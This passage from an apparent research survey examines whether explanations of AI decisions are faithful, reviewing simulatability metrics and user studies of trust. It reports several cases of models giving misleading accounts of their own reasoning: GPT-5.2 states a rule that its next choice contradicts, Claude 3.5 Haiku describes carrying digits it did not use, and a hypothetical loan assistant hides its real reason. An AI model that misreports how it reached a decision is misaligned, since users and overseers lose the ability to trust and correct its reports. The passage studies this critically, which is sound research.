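Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted neural networks that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, or classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Besides preventing leakage, the researchers blocked three other shortcuts:

- The networks were right a little over 80 percent of the time, so a student could have done well by working out the correct label. The researchers selected inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them.
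- In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the network's output half the time, so repeating the original output would score 50 percent.
- Students made their predictions once without explanations and again with them, on the same inputs. Any general skill at the task would show up in both rounds.

They tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule for when an output is very likely, such as when a certain word is present. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits to the input that eventually reverses the output. The prototype method shows the most similar example from a stored set, and the composite combines all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. Their average accuracy beforehand was 62.7 percent on reviews and 70.7 percent on income.

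| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

LIME's gain on income was the only statistically significant one in the table, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, which was also significant. But that method is itself a classifier, so its success doesn't show that it can explain an existing classifier. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits from the other methods.

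Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next answer right. The composite was among the highest-rated explanations but had no clear effect on accuracy.

An explanation of one output can be of little use for predicting the next. In one example, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When the researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the rating became negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive rating likely, so it didn't apply to the new sentence. LIME gave the three replaced words tiny weights, so a student would have expected the rating to stay the same. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were correct.

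### Hummingbirds, peas and dollar bills

When a language model explains an answer with a general reason, readers can apply that reason to very different questions. Chen and colleagues tested whether the model applies it too. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled readers about what the model would do.

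The study's main measure, precision, is the share of follow-up questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer, excluding questions on which the explanation implies no answer. On yes/no questions of general knowledge, precision was between 77 and 84 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the test can detect explanations that are badly wrong. People's ratings of plausibility could not replace this test, because they had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), even though the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.39).

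Predicting a model's answer to a follow-up question may require facts that the explanation does not contain. Chen and colleagues used a language model to write the follow-ups. In one example from its instructions, the first question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The answer is no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The predicted answer is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

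But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If the model had been trained to treat a bill as weighing 3 grams, it would answer no while still comparing weights as the explanation describes. The test would then count a faithful explanation as misleading. If the model has the right weight, the prediction succeeds partly because the predictor has it too. Mayne and colleagues use this example to argue that such questions mainly test world knowledge.

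Chen and colleagues recognised the problem and told participants to follow the model's stated reasoning wherever it applied, even if it was wrong, and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. This makes the judgements more consistent, but the model may fill the same gaps differently. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extended the test to longer answers, where the same problem could arise. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, explanations in this extended test helped more with tasks that require a skill than with tasks that require knowledge.

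Precision also lacks a baseline. A predictor who reads an explanation and gets 80 percent of the follow-ups right might have gotten 75 percent right without it.

### Measuring the gain

Mayne and colleagues designed a test to deal with both problems. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a second question, and predicts the model's answer to the second. It does this once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The researchers then calculate the normalised simulatability gain:

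NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the result is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the errors. A rise from 90 to 93.3 percent gives the same score, although it adds far fewer correct predictions. A score of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

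To avoid questions like the one about the dollar bill, the researchers took pairs of cases from seven existing datasets, 1,000 pairs from each. Most of the datasets were tables, and the researchers turned their rows into short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave a job. One dataset contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.

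The 18 models tested ranged from the very small Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other language models, rather than people, made the predictions. Self-explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with an average NSG between 0.11 and 0.37. In most cases, accuracy rose from a little over 70 percent to about 80 percent.

No explanation could have scored 1, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. The researchers asked two of the models every question repeatedly to calculate the highest score any predictor could reach, which was 0.78 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. The actual score was about 0.35 for both, so randomness explains some of the failed predictions but not most of them.

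For the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong after seeing between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of the explanations. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The count includes them whether or not the predictors would have been right without them, so some may come from pairs that were simply hard.

In one such case the explanation was clearly false as a general rule. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, killing the men.

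NSG also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It was 0.43 on diabetes and 0.06 on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. The 12B model scored −0.30 on those dilemmas.

### Swapping the explanations

Any sensible explanation of an answer might improve predictions, so a positive gain doesn't show that a model has reported its own criteria. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For example, a predictor might read Claude's explanation of why an employee will leave and then use it to predict GPT-5.2's answers. The researchers also excluded predictors related to the models involved.

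The table gives NSG as a percentage, averaged over the three strongest models in each family. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Model to predict | With its own explanation | With another family's explanation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

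In every model family, self-explanations improved predictions more than explanations written by models from other families, and the differences were statistically significant. But the explanations from other families still achieved between 88 and 95 percent of the improvement, although the models that wrote them had no access to the original model's computation. With baseline accuracy near 70 percent, the advantage of a self-explanation is roughly one extra correct prediction in every hundred.

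An outside model can write good explanations for predicting another model's answers because much of what helps people predict them is knowledge of the task. Any capable model can write that chest pain and an abnormal heart trace suggest heart disease, and most models will judge patients accordingly. A model's explanation of itself may still be accurate, since two models may rely on the same features, and then an explanation written by either would be right about both. But we can't tell from improved predictions alone whether an explanation accurately reports the model's own processing or is a good guess about how models in general treat such cases.

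The remaining advantage suggests that self-explanations contain something specific to the model. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, whereas Sonnet mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about another employee, who had more education and more years at the company. All five predictors got a model's answer right when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

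Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. The advantage can't come only from models rereading their own reasoning text, because the Gemma 3 models wrote none and still had a small advantage. But it could arise without self-knowledge. If training has taught a model to associate short service with resignation, that association could influence both its answer and its explanation, even if the model has no access to how it reached the answer. Other evidence is mixed. In a LessWrong post on training models to explain their own behaviour, researchers report that Qwen had no advantage in a test where introspective access to its processing should have given it one.

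Reasoning text shows a similar pattern on a different task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

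| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact matches, in points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or short span | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The influential sentences and words both came from an attribution method related to SHAP, but giving the predictor a whole sentence helped far more than giving it an isolated word. Rewriting the evidence as fluent text helped little.

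Reasoning text helped most, but much of its benefit also carried over between models. Llama 3's text raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models' answers. One example suggests why. A follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5 mini at first predicted that the model would give a date. After reading in the reasoning text that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. That fact about the passage would help predict any model that read the passage carefully. The text also came close to leaking the answer to the follow-up, which was supposed to be a separate question.

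Which explanations help prediction most depends on the task. In a smaller comparison by Mayne and colleagues, the Qwen 3 models' reasoning text helped predictors less than the explanations the models wrote for users. The reasoning text was on average more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find. If so, predictors did better with a short explanation that need not have contributed to the answer than with the text that did contribute.

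Researchers can reduce the role of general knowledge by studying models with unusual behaviour. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) warn that a predictor can score well on familiar tabular tasks by using knowledge of the task, even if the explanation is unfaithful. They trained three models to play the same game with different goals: one looked for diamonds, one collected as many items as possible and one avoided attacking monsters. Knowledge of the game is therefore not enough to predict which goal a given model will pursue.

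Kim and colleagues had language models write explanations of the players' moves. An evaluator, also a language model, used each explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do if the situation changed, and the researchers ran the player to check. Predictions based on an ordinary language model's explanations were right 14 percent of the time, although the explanations received nearly perfect scores for fluency and relevance. Accuracy rose to 46 percent when the system tested its claims on the player before presenting them. For instance, if a draft said that the player made a pickaxe to get iron, the system could remove the iron and check whether the player still made the pickaxe.

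### The gain depends on who is predicting

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped the strongest of their five predictors least. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 points, while the other three improved by 11 or 12. One reason is that the weaker predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one in 30 to 39 percent of cases without an explanation and in 15 to 20 percent with one. An explanation may therefore help by making a predictor less likely to expect a change, which requires very little information about how the model reached its answer.

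The gain can even disappear. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), simulators read a transcript and predicted how the model's behaviour would change if its input changed. The explanations came from two Qwen models, and the five simulators ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations gave no benefit. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the models' explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones, because the trained models made specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different.

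People seem to gain less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, which they attributed to a "robot". The volunteers predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain was largest, at 6 points, when the follow-up included extra facts. On follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 2 points.

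The volunteers' comments show how they used the explanations. One explanation, for a question about school lunches, mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible students. A volunteer reasonably inferred that the model would not think every student was guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer.

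In the same study, language models in the volunteers' role gained much more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The two results are not fully comparable because the language models could decline to guess. The weaker one was right only 40.5 percent of the time on one set of follow-ups before it saw the explanations, so some of its gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. On the questions that both had answered, a language model's prediction matched the volunteers' only about 60 percent of the time, and two random guessers would agree half the time. An NSG of 0.35 from language models is therefore weak evidence that the same explanations would help people.

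### Different computations can give the same predictions

A wrong prediction can refute an explanation if the explanation makes a definite claim. GPT-5.2 wrote that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal, and then it swerved, so that rule can't have governed both choices. Other failures are harder to interpret. Suppose the bank's model rejects anyone with a short credit history and also anyone who asks for a very large loan. An applicant has both problems, but the explanation mentions only the credit history. Someone who trusts it will predict approval once the history is longer, but the model will reject the applicant again because of the loan. The prediction is wrong, even though the short history alone was enough to cause the first rejection. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that counterfactual methods miss causes in this situation, where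 each of several causes is sufficient.

Successful predictions support claims about a model's behaviour much more than claims about the steps that produce it. If people who read that a model relies on length of service then predict its output better, and better than they would with another model's explanation, they have probably learned something about which features change that output. But NSG, like fidelity, depends only on outputs. If two models give the same output on every tested input, an explanation gets the same NSG for both, even if it correctly describes how only one of them works.

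Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 would do extremely well on this test. A child who has never learned to add could predict very few of the model's answers to such sums. After reading how to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens, the child could work out the sums and would predict every answer the model got right. The NSG would be 1, which Mayne and colleagues label "perfectly faithful", even though researchers found no sign of carrying when they traced the model. Testing more sums would expose the mistake only if the model's answer to one of them differed from the answer carrying gives.

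## Can users tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. The explanation was false, but only researchers who had traced the model's activations could tell. Other readers had no reason to doubt it, because the arithmetic was correct and most people learn the same method at school. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should never use people's opinions of an explanation to score its faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't already know the model's reasoning. They can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how a sensible model would decide, so their ratings measure plausibility.

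The same problem arises when researchers score an explanation against reasons that people consider correct. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive only because it mentions a famous director. A faithful explanation would name the director, but it would score badly against the words that a human reader thinks make the review positive. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that we need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes, and that such scores favour explanations of how the model ought to decide.

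By their argument, people's ratings can't measure faithfulness, but people might still notice some unfaithful explanations. Anyone who read that GPT-5.2 avoids intervening when the numbers are equal, and then saw it swerve in such a case, would know the explanation was wrong. To find out how often people notice, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, usually because they built the model or made up the explanation.

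Readers can easily confuse judging whether an explanation is faithful with judging whether the answer is right, or with spotting a flawed step. Suppose the bank's loan assistant writes that an applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,000 a month towards debts, and therefore spends half of their income on debt. It then rejects the application. A careful reader can spot the flawed step, because $1,000 is a quarter of $4,000. A reader who knows about lending may be able to judge whether the rejection was right. But if the assistant rejected the application because of a note from the branch manager, neither reader could tell from the text that the debts were not the real reason.

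### A bail model that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their bail model so that lawyers would reject it if they understood it. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The top facts to leave out were race and gender, and the top facts to include were earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. The model was a set of if-then rules, so they could show some students the model itself.

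Forty-one of these students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one of the three explanations, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
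| An explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the acceptable facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers calculated that trust was 9.8 times higher with the last explanation than with the model itself. The exact ratio means little because each group had only about ten students, and the 9.1 percent trust level for the model itself matches one student out of eleven. But the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

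The students applied their standards consistently. They rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the explanation, and most accepted it when they didn't. Their comments cited race and gender as the reason. But they could not tell when an explanation had left race and gender out. The fidelity figures didn't help, and higher ones wouldn't have either, because an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong feature. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

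None of the three explanations accurately listed what the model used. The one that mentioned race and gender also mentioned jail terms and missed court dates, which the model didn't use. The students who saw it mostly judged the model correctly, but this doesn't show that they could recognise a faithful explanation.

The other six students used an interactive tool that let them ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result makes sense because the tool could show them the evidence that a single explanation had left out.

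### Real and random highlights

The misleading explanations in the bail experiment were designed to be plausible. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) instead compared real explanations with random ones. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not on their own, then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, which were in fact the same ones, while seeing a classifier's decisions.

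The researchers used three classifiers, which were right on 97, 76 and 3 percent of test tweets. The last had learned from reversed labels. Some participants saw only the classifier's decisions. Others also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the words that most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. Of the 327 people who took part, 286 gave valid responses.

To check the highlights, the researchers deleted all the words that weren't highlighted and ran the classifier again. It made the same decision as on the full tweet at least 97 percent of the time with the real highlights, and 72 to 77 percent of the time with the random ones. Guessing would match about 50 percent of the time.

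Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust through a questionnaire and participants' behavior. The last column of the table shows how often participants switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Trust score | Gave up a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Real | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
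| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Real | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Real | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected the trust scores more than the highlights did. But with the 76 percent classifier, random highlights lowered trust significantly and real ones did not, so participants apparently noticed that something was wrong. They may have noticed only that the highlights were implausible, since four random words from a tweet will often include words like "the" or "my", which nobody would expect to make it offensive. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept highlights that look meaningful but don't reflect the classifier, though the bail experiment suggests they would.

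With the most accurate classifier, participants gave the same trust scores for real and random highlights, but they behaved differently. Those who saw real highlights gave up correct labels about twice as often as those who saw random ones, and six times as often as those who saw none. The difference between real highlights and none was statistically significant. The faithful explanations may therefore have misled people the most. However, these rates are based on few decisions, because the classifier was right 97 percent of the time and each participant had only about one chance to follow it into a mistake.

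The participants' other ratings also followed the classifiers' accuracy. Without highlights, they rated the best classifier 3.2 for predictability and the worst 2.1. Yet the worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best, so it was just as easy to predict.

### Telling people how faithful an explanation is

If people can't see whether an explanation is faithful, researchers could tell them. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, who reviewed imaginary image classifiers, each supposedly 97 percent accurate. Participants saw an image with some regions highlighted and chose one of five responses, from rejecting the classifier (−2) to recommending it (2).

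Each explanation came with an F-score between 0 and 1. The score was supposed to measure local fidelity, as the share of slightly altered images on which a simple explanatory model's output matched or nearly matched the classifier's. The researchers made up the scores, setting each one very high or very low, such as 0.95 or 0.05. They also highlighted either the region an expert would look at or an irrelevant one.

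One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors knew how to do and the students did not. The doctors rated a classifier higher when its highlights were on the relevant region, by 1.81 points if its F-score was high and 1.11 points if it was low. Both differences were significant. A high F-score raised the doctors' ratings much less, by 0.82 points when the highlighted region was relevant and 0.11 when it was not. Neither increase was significant after the researchers corrected for running 36 tests. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than any F-score.

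Something similar happened outside medicine. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. The students then judged butterfly classifiers by the highlighted region, much as the doctors had judged X-ray classifiers.

The evidence is thin for Han and colleagues' conclusion that laypeople, unlike experts, base their trust on faithfulness. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, the one from doctors judging butterflies. On the X-rays, a high F-score raised the students' ratings by only 0.32 points with one kind of highlight and 0.09 with the other. The students may have made little use of either kind of information.

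The result for experts is more informative. An F-score of 0.05 means that the explanation gives almost no information about the classifier. A doctor who sees that score should ignore the highlights, whether or not they are on the right part of the lung, and rely on the accuracy figure. But the doctors' ratings of the classifier differed by more than a point between the two cases. It also isn't clear that a low F-score should lower anyone's rating of the classifier, since the score describes the explanation. Han and colleagues asked only about the classifier, so we can't tell from their results whether participants understood that the explanation was unfaithful and still found it hard to disregard.

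### Empty and invented reasons

Some explanations contain no information about a decision. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason. A nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a meaningful one, but when complying had greater consequences, people paid more attention and an informative reason worked better. Eiband and colleagues later tested such "placebic" explanations with automated systems and found they could affect trust about as much as real ones.

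In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that sounded informative but had no connection to the prediction. They showed 80 people the lyrics and a short clip of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries and asked whether each song had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions supposedly made by an AI and could change their answers. A program actually generated the predictions from each participant's own answers, so that the predictions were right half the time and contradicted about half of the participant's correct answers.

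Half of the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction. For each one, the researchers picked a random line from the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had mattered most. One explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI had supposedly received only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

Fewer of the participants who saw these explanations followed the AI, and they were more critical of its performance, but they also reported more trust in it. Two details make this hard to interpret:

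- The group with explanations was better at the task before it saw any predictions, with 70 percent of answers correct compared with 63 percent, and it also took longer. These participants may have kept their own answers because they had thought harder about them.
- Only 31 of the 80 people completed the trust questionnaire.

Still, this is the second experiment in which reported trust and behaviour went in opposite directions. Among participants who used the 97 percent classifier, the group without highlights reported the most trust but was the least likely to follow it when it was wrong. A trust questionnaire therefore can't show whether an unfaithful explanation has changed what people do.

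People may be better at noticing false explanations when they can compare them with others. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters using a language model to write headlines. Some responses included an ordinary self-explanation, some included one that the researchers had told the model to make false, and some said only that the model had thought carefully. When participants rated responses one at a time, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between types of response. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations below those with ordinary ones, but above those that said only that the model had thought carefully.

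The ranking doesn't show that participants detected unfaithfulness. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary self-explanations were accurate, a limitation they acknowledge. Participants may have ranked the false explanations lower because they seemed less relevant or sensible, which would again be a judgement of plausibility. People usually see one chatbot response at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to normal use than the ranking.

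### Does reasoning text help people judge an answer?

Many users care less about how a model reached its answer than about whether the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge this when they can't easily work it out themselves. Participants had finished high school, and each judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a base payment of $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

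The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text, and a third saw a summary of that text written by GPT-4o mini. The last two groups saw explanations generated by another model, DeepSeek-V3, which received only the problem and the answer. One of these groups read arguments that the answer was right, and the other read arguments for and against it.

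According to the abstract, reasoning text and after-the-fact explanations are persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. It describes the arguments for and against as the only explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's own percentages point to a different conclusion.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | All judgements that were correct | Accepted answers that were wrong |
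|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 53.1 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning text | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 60.5 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 57.5 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

Reasoning text made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, rose from 6 to 21 points. Arguments for and against widened the gap by about as much, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by the same amount.

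The last column is what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They write that reasoning text and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone, but the column shows it was highest with the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to the five groups at random, so limited knowledge affected every group. If those who saw an explanation did better, the explanation probably helped.

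Another of the paper's tables gives slightly different figures, which lead to the same conclusion. Let r be the share of right answers that people accept, w the share of wrong answers they accept, and a the share of all their judgements that are correct. Half of the answers were right, so a is the average of r and 1 − w, which means that

w = 1 + r − 2a

When users saw only the answer, they accepted 60.9 percent of right answers and judged 53.8 percent of all answers correctly, which implies that they accepted about 53 percent of wrong answers. When they also saw reasoning text, they accepted 76.0 percent of right answers and judged 60.4 percent of all answers correctly, which implies that they accepted about 55 percent of wrong answers. The reasoning text therefore raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and acceptance of wrong answers by about 2.

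Few of these differences are statistically secure. The researchers' regressions compare each condition only with the arguments for and against, so they never test reasoning text against the answer alone, which is the comparison their headline needs. Of the 12 comparisons that concern accepting or rejecting answers, two were significant:

- People who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements than those who saw arguments for and against (p = 0.032).
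- People who saw only the argument for the answer accepted more wrong answers than those who saw both sides (p = 0.017).

A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the missing comparison, the rise in right answers accepted with reasoning text. This overstates the evidence because it treats every judgement as independent, when each participant judged four right answers. Reasoning text could also make people accept more wrong answers, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted runs from 44 to 63 percent.

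The headline fits other research better. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. In their own experiment, the argument for the answer came closest to this pattern, raising acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. Perhaps reasoning text helps more on maths and science problems because readers can check some of the steps. It seemed to help even people who said they could not solve a problem. Their judgements were correct 58.9 percent of the time with reasoning text and 46.7 percent with the answer alone.

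### Which explanation seemed to show how the model worked?

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, which comes closer to asking whether the explanation seemed faithful. Participants said yes for 56.5 percent of the reasoning texts, 64.0 percent of the summaries, 72.4 percent of the arguments for and against, and 83.0 percent of the arguments for the answer. The reasoning texts, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering, were rated lowest. The arguments for the answer were rated highest, although the model that wrote them had not produced the answer and had not been given the reasoning text. Both rates differed significantly from the rate for the arguments for and against.

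Reasoning text is not always faithful, so the correct ranking is not simply the reverse of this one. Participants may also have been rating how easy the explanations were to read, since the summaries and arguments were short, while the reasoning texts were long, repetitive and full of unformatted equations. If they were rating readability, the scores measure how clear the explanations were rather than how faithfully they described the model.

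Participants accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the reasoning text helpful, and 36 percent of the time when they did not. We calculate from the published percentages that about 55 percent of the answers with helpful texts were right, compared with about 44 percent of the others. Participants therefore relied heavily on the feeling of having understood the model, although it was only a weak sign that the answer was right.

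### Finding a flawed step

Readers can often check an individual step without knowing the final answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited through university classes. The researchers had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge using six prompts, each producing a different format. They kept only the 27 problems it solved correctly in every format. For nine of these, they made flawed versions of some of the texts, 42 in total, by inserting one wrong calculation or false premise into each.

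Every participant looked for errors in all six formats of one problem. Only some of the texts contained an inserted error. The table shows how often participants found the error, how often they reported an error in a correct text, and which format they preferred overall.

| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
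| Most common answer from five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions into smaller problems, although plain reasoning text helps them more. The results for plans support this most clearly. Plans were the most popular format, but participants located only 57.1 percent of the errors in them, compared with 95.5 percent in plain text. The preference was slight, with 13 votes for plans and 11 each for plain text and decompositions. Participants also found errors in decompositions almost as well as in plain text.

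Decompositions had the highest rate of false alarms, and participants most often named them as the best format for critical evaluation. But the false-alarm rates are based on very few judgements. They are consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 correct texts for plain reasoning and 5 in 24 for decompositions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests for any of these results. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so someone who had read a correct version could have found an error in another by comparing the two.

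The participants were less sure how the steps fitted together. When the researchers asked which step led most directly to the final answer, agreement between participants ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is consistent with the experiment by Levy and colleagues, in which people could rarely tell which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. People can apparently be good at finding a wrong calculation without agreeing on what it contributes.

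Participants could succeed at this task without judging whether an explanation was faithful. GPT-5 did not make the inserted errors, and they had no effect on the answers it had already given. A participant who found one learned that a step was flawed, but nothing about how GPT-5 had solved the problem. An explanation with no flawed steps can also be unfaithful. If the loan assistant corrected its arithmetic and wrote that the applicant spends a quarter of their income on debt, every step would be true, but the explanation would still leave out the manager's note.

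## Why do user studies rarely test generalisation or robustness?

A participant who finds a wrong calculation in GPT-5's working has checked one explanation of one answer. People who use a model at work meet new cases every day, some of them unlike anything in an experiment. Rong and colleagues leave "generalization or robustness" to future user studies, but these words can refer to four different properties:

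- A model is robust if it stays accurate under distribution shift, for example when a bank trains its loan model on older applicants and then uses it on students.
- An explanation is stable if it barely changes when the input barely changes, for example when an applicant earns one dollar more.
- A user's understanding transfers if it helps with new inputs. Someone who has read why the bank rejected ten applicants should be better at predicting its decision on an eleventh.
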